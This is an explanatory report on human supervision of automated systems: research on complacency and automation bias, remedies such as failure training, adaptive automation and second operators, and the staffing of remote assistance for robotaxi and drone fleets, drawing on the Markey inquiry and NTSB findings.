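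In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) reported that they tested licensed operators in a nuclear power plant simulator and did not find the predicted trade-off. They argued that results from simpler laboratory tasks may not apply to skilled people doing complex work. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied that the experiment was not a proper test because it had no measure of routine performance and may have had too few participants to detect the effect.

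An experiment that does not measure routine performance can test only one part of the trade-off. But designers cannot use a pattern averaged over many experiments to predict what will happen with a particular aid and trained staff. The RoboLeader experiment suggests that results may vary partly because operators with the same level of automation differ in what they can check a recommendation against. All three groups had the same level, yet the share of wrong recommendations they accepted ranged from 19 to 54 percent.

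### Less work without less checking

An aid is most likely to reduce workload safely when the operator can check its result without redoing the work. An operator may need a minute to calculate a route but only two seconds to see that it crosses a no-fly zone. Software that decides whether a blurred shape is a person saves less work, because the operator has to study the same image to check the answer.

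The operator also needs evidence that does not come from the aid. In the RoboLeader experiment, the commanders' messages provided this evidence, and the aid's reasons helped people find the relevant message. A reason that only repeats the aid's conclusion would be less useful. If a car's software mistakes a plastic bag for a rock, an explanation that the car has stopped for a rock will mislead the operator unless the camera view is clear enough to show the mistake.

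Even quick checks add up across a fleet. Suppose each drone makes a recommendation every four minutes, and each recommendation takes 12 seconds to check. Checking would take 40 percent of the operator's time with eight drones and 80 percent with sixteen, leaving only 20 percent for all other work. To enlarge the fleet and keep the checks, the designer would have to reduce the number of decisions the operator must check. For example, the software could make small, reversible changes on its own but require consent for a weapon launch or a route through traffic.

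Of the experiments with several drones, the 2002 study comes closest to showing that an aid can reduce work without reducing checking. Management by consent reduced workload on one rating method compared with manual control, and people caught more of the imperfect aid's false alarms than they did under management by exception. But the study compared checking only between these two kinds of aid, because people working manually had no recommendations to check. A stronger test would record workload, where people looked and how many planted errors they caught in the same sessions. If workload fell while people kept checking as often and catching as many errors, the aid would have removed work that the operator did not need to do.

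## What reduces complacency without overloading the operator?

Alert design, explanations and delegation interfaces affect how well operators check automation. An employer can also change the operators' training, how often they do the work themselves and how many of them share a fleet. All of these take time, and an operator who checks more has to do less of something else unless they have spare time.

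### Practice at dividing attention

People who do several tasks at once may keep dividing their attention the same way even when it works badly. Variable-priority training is meant to weaken this habit. Trainees practise all the tasks together while the instructor changes how much each one counts towards their score. Monitoring the automation might make up most of the score in one session and very little in the next. Trainees learn what they gain and lose by looking at each display more or less often, and they get used to shifting their attention deliberately.

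The method fits the view that complacency depends on where operators direct their attention, and it adds no tasks to a shift. But the evidence for it is limited. Metzger and colleagues tested it against complacency and found a trend towards better monitoring that was not statistically reliable. Dividing attention among a few fixed displays is also easier than choosing among a dozen vehicles whose needs change from minute to minute.

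### Seeing the automation fail

Another kind of training lets people experience automation failures before they start the job. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, compared this with only warning people that failures might occur. In their study, 24 engineering students supervised a simulated spacecraft life-support system, though the researchers excluded one who did not follow the instructions. An aid raised an alarm when something broke, diagnosed the fault and recommended a repair. The students also recorded a reading every minute and clicked on a symbol whenever it appeared.

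All the students heard that the aid could fail. During training, it missed two of ten faults for half of them, who then got feedback on their own fault detection. It worked perfectly for the others. In the 100-minute test, the aid handled the first nine faults correctly, but missed the 10th and 13th and misdiagnosed the 14th.

| | Warned only | Warned and shown misses |
|---|---|---|
| Checks per minute when no alarm was showing | 14.4 | 19.1 |
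| Overlooked the first fault the aid missed | 80% | 18% |
| Overlooked the second fault the aid missed | 22% | 18% |

The difference at the first miss is very large, even for such a small experiment. It had almost disappeared by the second miss, apparently because the other students had now seen the aid fail too. They seem to have learned about as much from that one failure as the first group learned from the training. The training is still useful because students can miss a fault in a classroom without harming anyone.

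It did not protect people from wrong advice. Of the students, 74 percent carried out the repair for the wrong diagnosis, with almost no difference between the groups. Bahner and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment, by Manzey, Bahner and Hüper (2006), in which the aid gave wrong diagnoses during training. Those trainees later checked its diagnoses more thoroughly, but they did not check the system more often when the aid reported no fault. People seem to learn to distrust the function that failed rather than the whole machine. A drone operator would therefore need to practise with alerts that fail to sound as well as with bad routes and mistaken identifications.

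More checking would probably have prevented many of the wrong repairs. Over the first nine faults, students who later rejected the wrong diagnosis looked at 89 percent of the readings needed to verify the aid's diagnoses, compared with 49 percent for those who accepted it. But about a fifth of those who accepted it had looked at everything needed to prove it wrong. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. That is fair if it means that some errors will remain, but training does have an effect, since seeing misses clearly helped with the first one.

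The students who had seen misses made about a third more checks. If each check took two seconds, the extra checks on a single life-support system would take up 15 percent of the operator's time. Bahner and colleagues do not report whether the side jobs suffered.

They also ran the test on the same day as the training, so it is unclear how long the benefit lasts. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, in *Misuse of automation*, report that failures affect people more strongly than good experiences do, so the lesson may persist. But a robotaxi worker might then see months of correct behaviour, which could weaken it. Refresher sessions seem a sensible precaution, though the experiment does not show how often people would need them.

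### Returning a task to manual control

Adaptive automation changes how much the machine does during the work. The trigger can be an event, such as three drones reaching their targets together, or a drop in performance, such as slower answers to messages. It can also be a bodily signal, such as pupil size or brain activity. Typically the software takes over a task when the operator seems busy and gives it back when they seem less busy. Doing the task by hand for a while should keep the operator's skills fresh and give them a reason to look at the display.

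Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, tested the effect of switching a task between manual and automated control on 24 young adults using a flight simulation. Participants tracked a target, monitored gauges and managed fuel. They did all three tasks by hand for ten minutes, had one task automated for ten minutes, then went back to doing all three by hand. They went through this cycle four times. A comparison group never had automation.

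When one task was automated, people tracked better and responded to the gauges faster, but the improvement in fuel management was not statistically significant. The benefits generally shrank with practice. Performance after the return to manual control was not reliably worse than before. However, the changes followed a fixed schedule, so the experiment did not test whether a system could choose the right moment to switch.

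The experiment also did not test whether manual work makes people better monitors afterwards, because it had no comparison group with continuous automation. The researchers planted small deviations in the automated task and asked about them later. People reported between 25 and 50 percent of them, depending on the task. The network simulation described earlier did show such a benefit, but it was an attempt to explain results from people, not separate evidence.

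A second experiment in the 1992 report suggests that recovery may be incomplete. Like the 1993 paper, it compared steady with varying reliability, but it then switched off the automatic detection of malfunctions for the last 20 minutes. People who had worked with steady reliability began to catch more malfunctions, but still fewer than those who had worked with varying reliability. Both groups had monitored well by hand at the start.

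When one person supervises a fleet, it would make more sense to give them back a small decision, such as choosing a drone's next route, than to have them fly each drone by hand in turn. An operator with eight drones who flew each for ten minutes would always be flying one, and each drone would get its turn only once every 80 minutes.

### Keeping one step in human hands

A designer can avoid repeatedly switching a task between the computer and the operator by leaving part of it permanently to the operator. In *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance*, Hancock (2013) tested full and partial automation with 12 pilots in a flight simulator. Under full automation, the computer found a target, identified it and fired the right weapon. Under partial automation, the pilot did the firing. In both conditions, pilots steered the aircraft and monitored its systems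 themselves.

Pilots responded faster to system problems under partial automation than under full automation, although they had more to do. Hancock had suggested that being responsible for an action without controlling it is itself a strain. A simpler possible explanation is that the fully automated trial added a task. Pilots learned beforehand that they would have to say how many targets the computer had correctly destroyed, so they had to keep a count. Counting only one target a minute was a light load, but it could still have slowed them a little.

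### A ground station that follows the operator's gaze

*Adaptive Ground Control System of Multiple-UAV Operators in a Simulated Environment* (Lim, Choi and Yang, 2019) compared an adaptive ground station with a conventional one. Thirty people at a Korean university each used both to supervise six simulated drones that flew themselves. When a drone entered a target area, the operator had to find a target in a photograph and press the right button before the drone left.

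The adaptive station showed how many seconds remained for each drone and changed colour when time was short. It also recommended which drone to serve first, based on the state of the missions, the operator's usual speed and gaze data from a camera.

| | Conventional | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per job, seconds | 3.20 | 2.93 |
| Jobs completed | 95.4% | 97.3% |
| Jobs done correctly | 88.4% | 90.4% |
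| Pupil diameter, mm | 4.32 | 4.18 |

The gains were statistically reliable but small, with people getting about three more jobs right out of 170. Lim and colleagues take the smaller pupils as a sign of lower workload, though the coloured panels may also have changed how much light reached the eye. Blinking and the share of time spent looking steadily at one place did not differ reliably. The order of the sessions is also unclear, because the procedure lists the conventional station first while the results describe a random order. If the conventional station always came first, practice could explain much of the improvement.

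Much of the benefit may not have come from adapting to the operator. Participants rated the colour changes on the control panels and the countdown as the most helpful additions, and both depended only on the time remaining. They rated the recommended drone, the only feature that used gaze, much lower. The station never took over a task or gave one back, and it made no planted errors, so the experiment provides no evidence about complacency.

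### When the system changes at the wrong moment

A system that responds to workload has to measure it, and the measures are noisy. Suppose an operator is overloaded for 5 percent of an eight-hour shift, and the software checks for overload every minute. If it detects 90 percent of the overloaded minutes but also mistakes 10 percent of the normal ones for overload, it will intervene about 67 times, and about 46 of those interventions will be mistakes. If the operator needs 20 seconds to notice and absorb each mistake, the mistakes will take up about 15 minutes of the shift.

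When the system takes over a task, the operator's workload falls, which may prompt the system to hand the task straight back. Designers can reduce this switching by using separate thresholds, for example taking over when estimated workload rises above 70 and returning the task only when workload falls below 50. The system then switches less often but also later.

Even a well-timed change takes attention. Hancock considers the burden of handing control back and forth the main problem with cycling between manual and automatic operation. A similar problem appeared in an experiment with search robots. Gao, Cummings and Solovey, in *Modeling Teamwork in Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots*, alerted operators who had spent more than 30 seconds on one robot. In one version the operator could ignore the alert, and in another the software moved them to a random robot five seconds later. Among operators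 who each had their own robots, victims waited an average of 88 seconds to be marked with the optional alert, 103 seconds with no alert and 129 seconds with the forced move. The number of victims found did not change reliably.

Using workload as the trigger also means that the software takes over a task when the operator is busiest with other work, which is when people are most likely to neglect automation. If the shift stays busy, the software may never give the task back. A system meant to reduce complacency would also need to track the time since the operator last checked the task.

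### Sharing a fleet between two people

A second operator could provide time for checking without sophisticated software. How much more a pair achieves than one person depends partly on the task. In *Beyond Robot Fan-Out*, Whetten, Goodrich and Guo had 16 people work alone and 32 in pairs to clear explosives from a simulated site. Half of the individuals and half of the pairs had six robots that searched buildings for bombs. The rest had those six plus eight that swept the ground for mines. The pairs were married couples or friends, and could communicate by text chat.

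In 20 minutes, people working alone with six robots found an average of 5 bombs, and pairs found about 7. Pairs kept more robots active in total, but there were only five buildings, and extra robots in the same building did little to speed up the search. Whetten and colleagues call this task saturation.

With both kinds of robot, people working alone found 28 mines and pairs found 30.5, so doubling the staff added only 9 percent. Most of the mines were near the entrances to the buildings. Once operators had cleared these, the remaining mines were scattered, harder to find and less important. Whetten and colleagues call this task diffusion. In both cases, the task itself limited how much a second person could add.

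Adding a second operator made the work easier. With 14 robots, each member of a pair answered 42 percent more of a commander's questions than someone working alone and rated time pressure 27 percent lower. Pairs that split the mine-sweepers more unevenly found more mines (a correlation of 0.89). But this result comes from only eight pairs, and those with more uneven splits may have found more mines because they had more mine-sweepers running.

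Whetten and colleagues used a computer simulation to explore how spare time could help operators. Two operators with five robots each outperformed one operator with ten, even after losing 20 percent of their performance to communication. But the model assumes that a robot's performance improves with operator attention, up to a maximum, and it leaves out human errors and any performance lost when switching between robots. The simulation shows how spare capacity might help, but not whether real pairs would use it to check more.

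### One shared pool or two separate fleets

Gao and colleagues compared two ways of dividing 24 robots between two people. In 12 pairs, each person had 12 robots, while in the other 12 pairs, both people could see and control all 24. Each pair spent three 25-minute sessions looking for victims and marking them on a map.

Pairs who shared the robots found about as many victims as pairs with separate robots, but rated their workload lower. The difference was mainly in the partner with the higher workload, who reported less strain when the other could step in. Pairs who shared robots also talked more, for 178 seconds of a session (about 12 percent of the time) compared with 53 seconds for pairs with separate robots. Among the pairs who shared, those who talked more made fewer marking errors. The talk may have helped, or pairs who worked well together may have both talked more and made fewer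 errors.

Gao and colleagues think partners were balancing the load between them. Partners in the sharing pairs also differed more in how many victims they found, which fits that explanation but equally fits one person leaving the work to the other. The researchers also simulated pairs in which one operator was sometimes idle by choice. In those pairs, separate fleets kept the workload more even when tasks arrived evenly, but sharing was better when most tasks fell on one half of the fleet.

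### Does a second person catch the machine's mistakes?

Two people may both trust the same wrong answer. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* reports automation bias in teams as well as individuals, so adding a colleague does not remove it. A team could still show less bias than one person, but neither shared-fleet experiment tested this. In the experiment by Gao and colleagues, the errors that pairs corrected were their own misplaced marks, and nobody worked alone for comparison.

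In the 1993 experiment, people with steady automation caught 33 percent of its failures. Two such people would together catch about 55 percent if their lapses were independent. Their lapses probably would not be independent, since both people would have seen the same long run of good performance. Each might also check less because the other is there. If each person's catch rate fell to 18 percent, the pair would do no better than one person had done alone.

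A second person is more likely to help if they have a specific checking task and their own evidence, such as the raw camera view, instead of the same recommendation. This follows from the reasons people miss errors, but it still needs testing with a fleet.

### How the remedies compare

| Remedy | Evidence that it reduces complacency | Cost to operators | Tested with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variable-priority training | A trend only | Training time | One simulated cockpit |
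| Seeing failures in training | Strong for the first missed alarm after training with misses; more checking of diagnoses after training with wrong ones | About a third more checks after training with misses | One life-support system |
| Short returns to manual control | Some, mostly indirect | Manual work and changeovers | One simulated cockpit |
| Adaptive ground station | Not tested | Slightly less load, if any change | Six drones |
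| Second operator | Not tested with a fleet; teams also show bias | Lower load each, more talking | 6 to 24 robots |

Remedies for complacency have been tested with one person supervising one system, while the studies with many vehicles measured workload and output. Training with automation failures has the best evidence, but an employer would have to free up time for the extra checking. Suppose the operator who spends 27 percent of their time glancing at eight robots is busy 65 percent of the time in total. A third more checking would raise this to about 74 percent, past the level at which performance tends to suffer. Removing one robot would bring it back to about 64 percent.

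## What do working robotaxi and drone fleets show?

Robotaxi companies report one remote worker for every 20 to 40 cars or more, several times as many vehicles as people could manage in most of the experiments. Workers give advice when a car requests it, so they don't have to watch every car for signs of trouble. Problems arise when many cars request help at once, a worker gives a wrong answer, or a car needs help but doesn't request it.

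### Vehicles per remote worker

Waymo, the leading US robotaxi company, kept its staffing numbers confidential until February 2026, according to Understanding AI's *Waymo just revealed a crucial statistic for scaling its technology*. That month, US Senator Edward Markey questioned seven companies about their remote staff. Ryan McNamara (2026), replying for Waymo, wrote that about 70 remote assistance agents were on duty worldwide at any given time, for a fleet of over 3,000 vehicles. About half of the agents work in the Philippines and the rest in Arizona and Michigan.

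Dividing 3,000 cars by 70 agents gives 43 cars per agent. This is not Waymo's own ratio, and McNamara lists operator-to-vehicle ratios among the things the company will not publish. Elektroniktidningen (2026), a Swedish electronics magazine, credits the calculation to an investor newsletter and puts the Chinese company Pony.ai at 20 cars per operator.

WeRide (2026), another Chinese company, reports that its ratio in China rose from 10 cars per remote worker in 2024 to 40 by March 2026. It credits an upgraded remote assistance system and better handling of rare situations. But Elektroniktidningen reports only three WeRide cars per operator in Saudi Arabia, so the ratio can differ more than tenfold within one company.

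Waymo's fleet has grown since February. Jalopnik's *Puke And Poop Are Just Part Of The Nightmare* put it at over 3,800 vehicles in September 2026, and AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026) reports recall filings that cover 4,488. Jalopnik still used the February figure of 70 agents. That figure is a poor guide to the current ratio, which would be 64 cars per agent with the newest fleet count, because McNamara had written that staffing would change as the cars improved.

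Companies have a commercial reason to report high ratios. WeRide's chief executive, Tony Han, told investors on an earnings call (2026) that the new ratio made labour cost "marginal". Pony.ai's Wang Haojun, quoted by Longport, an investor news site, said fleet size and the remote assistance ratio were the keys to operating driverless cars on a large scale.

### Why the ratios are not fan-out

The companies' ratios give the number of fleet cars per worker, not the number a worker can operate at once, and many of those cars may be parked or charging. Waymo (2026) says in its public statement on remote assistance that its cars drive over four million miles a week, or about 24,000 miles in an average hour. If cars on the road average 15 miles an hour including stops, which is a guess, about 1,600 are driving at a typical moment, or 23 per agent. More cars will be out on a Friday evening than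 at four in the morning.

The result also depends on which workers a company counts. Waymo counts agents on duty. Keeping 70 agents on duty around the clock takes about 294 employees working 40 hours a week, so a company that counted employees would report 10 cars per worker for the same operation. Changing the definition could therefore raise the reported ratio from 10 to 40. Nothing suggests that WeRide did this, but its announcement does not define the workers or the cars it counted.

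Other people also keep the cars running. Waymo's 70 agents include its Event Response Team, which handles collisions, police and towing, but not the workers who clean and charge the cars. Motional may send staff to a car that is still stuck after remote advice. Futurism cites a January 2026 report that Tesla appeared to have people following its robotaxis in other cars, presumably as a precaution. A ratio of cars to remote staff would not count these people, although they would be doing much of the watching.

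Even a carefully defined ratio would describe how a company staffs its fleet, not how many cars a worker could handle. A cautious company may keep many agents idle in case many cars need help at once, while another may keep its agents working near their limit. WeRide's rise from 10 to 40 cars per worker could mean that its cars need less help, that its workers are busier, or both.

### Advice and remote driving

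When a Waymo car meets an ambiguous scene, it sends a request, which software assigns to a free agent certified for that kind of task. The agent might check whether the cabin is clean or suggest a path around an obstacle, and then returns to a shared pool to wait for the next request. The car keeps control throughout and can reject the advice. McNamara says the car resolves the vast majority of requests before an agent answers.

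Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro and Zoox told Markey that their remote staff also give only advice or approval. Tesla's operators can do more. Karen Steakley (2026), replying for Tesla, wrote that they can move a car a short distance forwards or backwards, change its route and, as a last resort, drive it. They can take over only when the car is moving at 2 miles an hour or less, and the software then limits it to 10 miles an hour. Steakley wrote that remote driving lets an operator promptly move a badly placed car that would otherwise have to wait for someone to reach it.

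A specially trained Waymo agent can prompt a stopped car to creep forward at 2 miles an hour, at fixed steering angles, to get it out of a fast lane and onto the shoulder. This is closer to remote driving than Waymo's term "advice" suggests. As of February 2026, nobody had used the tool outside training.

An operator who is driving one car remotely cannot respond to requests from other cars, so a three-minute recovery would take as much time as six 30-second responses. If Tesla's operators rarely drive, this will hardly affect how many cars each can serve, but the company does not disclose how often they drive.

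Transmission delay also matters more for remote driving than for remote advice. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026) cites research suggesting that a 300-millisecond delay can make remote driving dangerous. In that time a car travels about 1.3 metres at 10 miles an hour and 4.7 metres at 35, which is a good reason to set a low speed limit for remote driving. The companies that gave figures reported typical one-way delays of 80 to 300 milliseconds. Waymo reported 150 milliseconds for agents in the United States and 250 for those abroad. Tesla and Aurora gave no figures.

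Markey's office considers the longer delay a serious risk of Waymo's overseas staffing, but the delay matters less when a worker only gives advice. The worker needs seconds to read a scene and choose an answer, so another tenth of a second adds little, and the car is responsible for avoiding collisions in the meantime. The scene can still change before the answer arrives, which is why the companies stress that their cars check advice before acting on it.

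### When many cars ask at once

A ratio of cars to agents that works on an ordinary afternoon can fail when cars need more help than usual. If one agent serves 43 cars, each car sends one request an hour (an invented rate), and each request takes 30 seconds to answer, the agent is busy for 21.5 minutes of the hour, or 36 percent of the time.

If the questions arrive at random, a standard result from queueing theory gives the average wait before the agent starts on one:

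average wait = ρ × s / (2 × (1 − ρ))

Here s is the time each answer takes, and ρ is the share of time the agent is busy. The wait grows much faster than the number of questions:

| Questions per car per hour | Agent busy | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36% | 8 seconds |
| 2 | 72% | 38 seconds |
| 3 | 108% | Keeps growing |

At three requests an hour, the agent receives 64.5 minutes of work every hour and so falls another 4.5 minutes behind. The queue cannot clear until the cars send requests less often or someone else helps.

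Sharing calls among many agents, as Waymo does, nearly removes the ordinary waits. With 70 agents in one pool, each busy 36 percent of the time, an agent would almost always be free when a car needed help. The benefit is smaller if only a few agents have the certificate that a request requires. It also depends on cars needing help at different times. If all 43 cars assigned to a single agent requested help at once, the last would wait 21 minutes. The wait would be just as long if a whole fleet of 3,010 cars requested help at once from a pool of 70 agents. Pooling helps more when the problem is limited to one city, because agents can help the cars there while cars in other cities drive themselves.

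Zoox plans for such surges by watching how busy its remote staff are. If necessary, it brings in more staff, moves calls to another centre or makes fewer robotaxis available. With the last option, the company sheds load before an overloaded worker has to choose which cars to neglect.

### The San Francisco power cut

Waymo had such a surge on 20 December 2025, when a substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco. Fortune (2025) reports that some Waymo cars stayed stopped at dark traffic lights, while others stopped in the middle of intersections and forced drivers to go around them. Waymo temporarily suspended its service.

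Waymo gave its own account of the outage in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). Its software treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but a car sometimes sends a request for a person to confirm that it should proceed. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and the outage caused a "concentrated spike" in these requests. This created a backlog, and some answers came late enough to add to the congestion.

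The number of crossings alone does not explain the backlog. Even if each of the 7,000 crossings had prompted a 30-second question, 70 agents could have answered them all in 50 minutes, or 58 hours of combined work. The requests must have been tightly bunched, they must have taken longer than 30 seconds each, or too few qualified agents must have been free. Cars that never got across would also have added requests not counted in this estimate. Waymo has not published how many agents were on duty that day or how long they took over each question.

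Delay could then have created more work. According to an analysis by Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (CIS), some robotaxis were blocking others. The job had changed from answering independent questions to coordinating vehicles. Staff might have had to free one car before another could move, which is difficult if the system treats every car as a separate case.

Waymo's main remedy was to reduce the number of confirmation requests, which it had introduced as a precaution when its fleet was smaller. After the outage, it began giving the cars information about power cuts so that they could cross more decisively. This shortens the queue more reliably than hiring for a rare emergency, but it also removes a human check from an unusual situation. Whether that makes the cars less safe depends on how often the people answering had caught a mistake, which Waymo has not published.

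### A wrong answer about a school bus

A remote worker can also give a car the wrong answer when there is no time pressure. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) describes a case from Austin, Texas, in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms extended. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop for it.

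The car then sent remote assistance a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus illegally, one of them directly behind the Waymo, but nobody crashed.

The NTSB had not determined the probable cause when it published these preliminary findings in March 2026. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months. The findings do not explain why the agent answered "No". The agent may have had a poor view, misread the scene or answered too quickly. Complacency is also possible, if most such questions had turned out to be false alarms, but there is no evidence for it. The agent was in the United States, so distance was not the problem in the way Markey's office feared.

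All seven companies told Markey that their cars would not follow dangerous advice, but his office cites the Austin incident as a reason for doubt. A car can reject a suggested path if its sensors detect a cyclist in the way. The safeguard is weaker when the car needs a person to identify something, because its own evidence is then uncertain and a confident wrong answer may determine what it does. In Austin, the car had already made the safe choice by stopping, and requiring a second opinion before it moved would have caused only a short delay.

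The software was a weak point too. Austin's school district had reported several Waymo cars passing stopped buses since the start of the school year, and in December 2025 Waymo had recalled the software of 3,067 vehicles. The NTSB describes an answer from remote staff only in the January case, so the other incidents do not show how often remote staff make this mistake.

Some mistakes never reach a remote worker, because a car that does not detect a problem will not request help. AutoSpies describes a crash on 8 May 2026 at an intersection where police were directing traffic by hand. A Waymo car stopped when an officer directed it to, but other traffic then blocked its view of the officer. The intersection looked clear, so the car moved forward and hit another vehicle.

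Collisions also give remote staff work that takes much longer than answering a yes-or-no question. The NTSB reports that after a Waymo car struck a student in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries, an agent in Novi called 911 and later directed the car to the kerb. An agent handling a collision cannot help other cars, so staffing estimates based on the average answer time for routine questions would be too low.

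### What the companies do not disclose

None of the seven companies told Markey how often remote staff help their cars, so the staffing figures are very weak evidence of how independent the cars are. Waymo has 70 agents on duty, and its cars together drive about 340 miles each hour for every agent. If an answer takes 30 seconds, that staffing could serve cars that need an answer about every 4 miles, which would keep agents busy 70 percent of the time. It could also serve cars that need one only every 340 miles, which would keep agents busy less than 1 percent of the time.

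Motional reported that about 90 percent of its remote interactions in 2022 concerned unusual stationary obstacles, compared with only about 6 percent by March 2026. This suggests its cars became better at getting around obstacles, but Motional did not disclose the total number of interactions, which could have risen while the share fell.

Public information about answer times is almost as limited. Waymo says that the average time from request to answer is "a matter of seconds", but the average could be that short even if some waits were long enough to block a street. If 990 questions take 5 seconds each to answer and 10 take 10 minutes each, the average is only about 11 seconds. A more useful disclosure would give the longest waits and the number of cars blocking traffic at the time.

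No company published how often its staff give wrong answers. Motional said that remote assistance had never contributed to a crash or near miss, but this excludes errors that did no harm. Small error rates matter in a large fleet. If Waymo's cars needed one answer every 100 miles, agents would give 40,000 answers a week, and 99.9 percent accuracy would still mean 40 wrong answers a week.

Several companies did disclose working hours. Tesla's operators typically do 7.5 hours of active work per shift, and May Mobility's do just under seven, with a 10-minute break for every 75 minutes worked. Waymo's sample shifts last nine hours. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) describes 12-hour day and night shifts at Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, with breaks away from the workstation. The laboratory studies of remote supervisors lasted from minutes to a few hours, so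 they provide little evidence about the tenth or eleventh hour of a shift.

Aurora, May Mobility and Waymo also restrict or ban personal phones where their remote staff work. This should reduce distraction, but it does not give staff anything to do between calls. Waymo lets tired agents log out and automatically reassigns their work to others in the pool, an option that someone with a fixed set of vehicles would not have.

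The companies withhold the rest mainly because they regard it as commercially sensitive. McNamara argues that request rates would give competitors insight into Waymo's engineering progress and growth plans. Tesla calls its withheld information trade secrets, and Nuro adds that disclosing details could create security weaknesses. May Mobility argues that companies measure remote assistance differently, so the numbers would not be comparable and could mislead.

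McNamara also says the raw number of requests is not a meaningful measure of the cars' performance, because the cars often request help when they could proceed without it, then resolve the situation on their own. This is a fair objection to counting every request as a failure. But Waymo also withheld another figure Markey had requested, the share of sessions that led to human input that changed the car's plan, which would have avoided much of this problem.

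Markey's office replies that the public needs these numbers to judge how autonomous the cars are and what risks they pose. Missy Cummings, the engineer who ran the four-drone experiment with Mitchell, argues in remarks quoted by Futurism that companies keep quiet because disclosure would make clear "how not-capable these systems really are". She may be right, but nobody can check without the data, and a high request rate could also come from a cautious design. Companies worried about competitors could still give the figures to a regulator in confidence, with common definitions of a request, an answer and an error.

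### One person and a hundred drones

The most relevant US work on commercial drones is A26, a project the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) funded through ASSURE, a group of universities that research drones. *Establish Pilot Proficiency Requirements* (Adams, Uriarte, Sanchez and colleagues, 2022) examined what a person would need to supervise several drones safely in US airspace.

The work began with a review of about 100 earlier publications. Most described simulator experiments, and none tested real aircraft on missions like those that companies plan. The simulations often lacked realistic flight behaviour, and participants generally had neither a drone certificate nor piloting experience. The studies relied heavily on participants' ratings of their own workload, trust and awareness. Very few measured safety directly, for example by counting collisions, lost drones or breaches of airspace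 rules.

The team then developed two scenarios with help from industry experts. In one, a person in a climate-controlled room supervises up to 100 identical delivery drones, each doing an independent job. In the other, a person in difficult terrain supervises up to 11 drones of different types that work together to light controlled fires along a ridge. The smaller group may be harder to supervise because its drones have to be coordinated.

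For the delivery scenario, the researchers wrote 38 variations with an unexpected event and 10 with a distraction for the supervisor. They used computer models of a supervisor's performance to explore both scenarios and identify which factors people should be tested on. They also proposed nine classes of measures the FAA could use to reduce hazards.

The researchers therefore chose 100 drones as a scenario to study and did not show that one person can handle that many. The project had planned a simulation with human participants but dropped it in a 2021 revision and expanded the modelling instead. A model can show where overload is likely if its assumptions are right, but it cannot establish whether a real supervisor would still be checking the drones after months of uneventful deliveries. Adams, Uriarte and colleagues concluded that the FAA needed answers to further questions before it could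 issue substantial rules for one person supervising many drones.

In 2022, US rules for small commercial drones prohibited one person from operating more than one aircraft at a time (section 107.35 of the federal aviation regulations). Deliveries, farming, inspections and firefighting were expected in 2022 to benefit from a change. For robotaxis, Senator Ed Markey's office found in March 2026 that no federal standards governed remote assistance, so each company set its own ratio of cars to remote workers.

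Some narrower rules and guidance exist. Zoox says it follows California's training requirements for remote staff, and an industry consortium published voluntary guidance in 2023 that covers training and how staff should respond to requests. Aurora says it follows that guidance, and an outside auditor checked Waymo's practices against it in 2025. The guidance distinguishes advising a car from driving it, which matters for safety. But a company could follow that distinction and still have too few people to handle its cars' requests during a power cut.
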